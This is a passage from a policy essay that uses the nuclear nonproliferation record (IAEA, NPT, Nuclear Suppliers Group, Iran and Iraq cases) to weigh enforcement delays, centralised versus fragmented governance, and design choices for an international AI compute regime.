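| Iran's hidden plants: from exposure to referral | About three and a half years | Two or three model generations later |
| Iraq's secret programme: from discovery to the Additional Protocol | Six years | Three to six generations later |
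| IAEA: from founding to a model inspection agreement | About thirteen years | Six to thirteen generations later |

Only the procedures with fixed deadlines could finish before the training run ended, and governments wrote those for one country under a deal that is no longer in effect. The full route would be too slow even if nobody asked for an extension. Belfield also expects the AI institutions to take years or decades to build.

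Delay would do more harm in an AI regime than in the nuclear one because the banned activity would take fewer chips each year. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and the agency's board takes as long to refer a case as the IAEA's board took with Iran. A training run that needed 32,000 chips at the start would need only about 700 by the time of the referral, and the agency would be dealing with many more possible offenders.

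A slow penalty could still deter a country that wants to stay at the frontier, because that country would need new chips every few years. It would be much less of a deterrent to a country that wanted one particular model and could keep it once the training run was finished.

### One agency or several?

Governments have not settled whether AI needs a new agency. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Türkiye proposed a UN convention, and Germany and Singapore proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting. Finland and Norway led a declaration, backed by more than 30 countries, that urged governments to explore whether a new institution is needed. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of a commentary, instead appears to treat the same declaration as a call to create one.

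In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp compare governing AI through one central body with governing it through many. They take most of their examples from trade and the environment and none from nuclear governance, so the nuclear record is a new test of their arguments. Their later article, *Fragmentation and the Future*, adds security regimes to the examples. Both papers warn that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

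Cihon and colleagues think a single body would have more political power than several separate ones. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization (WTO). Because no body had similar authority over the environment, the ozone treaty encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and governments took decades to correct this. The nuclear record is weak evidence against their view. The IAEA gained influence without a merger in 1992, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group made sales depend on IAEA inspections. The Security Council has more power than either body, yet many cases stall there.

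Cost also favours a single body, because poorer governments and campaign groups cannot afford to send people to every meeting. Nuclear governance has a similar problem, since small countries can lack the staff to combine what the separate bodies send them. The savings could be larger with AI because, as Cihon and colleagues point out, separate AI bodies would all have to hire the same scarce machine-learning experts, whereas the IAEA and the test-ban organisation mostly needed different specialists.

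Cihon and colleagues argue, however, that a central body would be slow to create. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on a 26% tariff cut in eight months, while a round of talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce a 38% cut among 125 parties. Nuclear negotiations also slowed as more governments had to agree, and keeping the bodies separate did not prevent this. The Security Council's fifteen members adopted Resolution 1540 in months, but the treaty behind the separate test-ban organisation has still not taken effect after thirty years. These cases are therefore stronger evidence for small memberships than for several bodies.

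Cihon and colleagues also argue that several bodies are safer, because all of them would have to fail at once. That is true only if the bodies can do each other's work. In the host's case, each body depends on the one before it. If noticing the run, inspecting it, finding a breach and refusing chips each succeeded 80% of the time, independently, all four would succeed in about 41% of cases (0.8⁴). A single agency would face the same four steps, so the calculation is a better argument for reliable handovers than for a merger. Separation did help with North Korea, where foreign seismic stations recorded nuclear tests after the IAEA's inspectors had left, because the stations did not depend on the inspectors.

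Lobbyists would find it cheaper to capture one body than many. But Cihon and colleagues note that powerful interests can afford to send people to every forum, so they may benefit from having many bodies too. In nuclear governance, states have influenced both kinds of body. West Germany and Japan won light inspections inside the IAEA in the early 1970s. Two decades later, American intelligence used UNSCOM, the separate commission for Iraq, which had many inspectors on loan from governments. Independent staff probably matter more for preventing capture than the number of bodies.

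The best evidence from the nuclear record for having several bodies is that they make it easier for states to participate. Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off between broad membership and strict rules, citing the Paris climate agreement, which has few legal obligations partly so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The Carnegie Endowment paper argues that separate bodies can each choose suitable members and start work without a treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan, for example, belong to the IAEA but have not joined the NPT. But when states can choose which parts to join, work that powerful states dislike, such as inspecting warheads, may be left undone.

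Small clubs can also spread their rules beyond their members. The Carnegie Endowment paper cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. The task force rates countries' controls, banks tend to avoid countries on its blacklist, and the Security Council later accepted its standards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists spread similarly through Resolution 1540. An AI club could rate the host unsafe, and companies might then stop investing there even if the exporting governments disagreed about chips.

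Cihon and colleagues think forum shopping can help or hurt. Rich countries used it to get stronger patent rules, and campaigners used it to get a treaty banning landmines. Companies also choose between forums. Leading AI firms joined an expert group at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority. In nuclear governance, votes in the General Assembly got stalled texts and talks past vetoes, but did not bring in the states that had objected. That mildly favours having several bodies.

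According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, strict Western conditions could drive countries towards China as an alternative supplier. A single agency would not prevent this, since China supplied Pakistan while China was a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Separate bodies may also learn to cooperate without a central authority, as trade agreements did before they came together in the WTO decades later. Cihon and colleagues recommend monitoring AI bodies for conflict, coordination and unfilled gaps before deciding whether to centralise. After about fifty years, however, the nuclear suppliers still do not share their notices of refused sales with the IAEA. On this point the record supports having one body, or at least separate bodies with a duty to share information from the start.

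### Choices for the founders of an AI regime

Inspectors and export officials should both be able to read Belfield's chip register from the day it opens. Once a body holds information by itself, its members have reasons to keep it to themselves, as with the nuclear suppliers' notices. The agency's right to read the register would be easier to secure before chip companies and their governments grow used to keeping it private. Model testers, whose results are more sensitive, could send other bodies their verdicts without the details.

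An agency should also be able to start work before its treaty takes effect. The test-ban commission has built most of its planned stations this way, but until its treaty is in force it cannot inspect a site or require any country to send data. The founders of an AI agency could let its treaty take effect after a set number of ratifications, as the treaty banning nuclear weapons did, so that no single country could hold it up by refusing to ratify.

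If a treaty took effect without the chip suppliers, its members would have little to withhold. The suppliers could therefore agree on export rules informally, as nuclear suppliers did, and leave the treaty to cover inspections. An informal arrangement would also make it easier to include Taiwan.

The Iran deal reduced the risk of a blocked referral by letting one official raise a concern and one government start the countdown to restoring UN sanctions. An AI agency could likewise let its head, or a few members together, pause chip deliveries to a suspected state for 30 days. Governments might abuse this power against commercial rivals, so the pause should lapse unless a majority of the board confirms it. A permanent appeals officer could hear the accused state, as the Security Council's ombudsperson hears people on its terrorism list.

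None of this would restrain the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or China, if it stayed outside the agency. Belfield suggests that the agency could oversee the US-led allied project and the firms licensed to run its models. But the United States would host, guard and largely run the project, and as the agency's most powerful member it would mostly set the terms of that oversight.

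Belfield also argues that rivals could take some comfort from the project's gradual growth, since its partners could hardly hide another project of similar size. That would be less reassuring if better algorithms made dangerous runs possible on far fewer chips.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, whose commentary PYMNTS summarises, propose that middle powers such as India, Japan and Brazil open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept testing and independent audits. That would give the middle powers some influence over American and Chinese companies, but it would not cover a system that a government kept for its own use.

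The NPT left checks on its leading powers to a later treaty that governments never concluded. If the United States and China will not accept inspectors at the start, an AI regime's founders could at least ask each of them for an inventory of its advanced chips. The nuclear-weapon states never gave the IAEA such an inventory of their bomb material. The two countries could exchange chip inventories through the AI incident channel they have agreed to set up. The inventories would be easier to draw up now than later, because chip records are recent and most of the companies that hold them are still in business.
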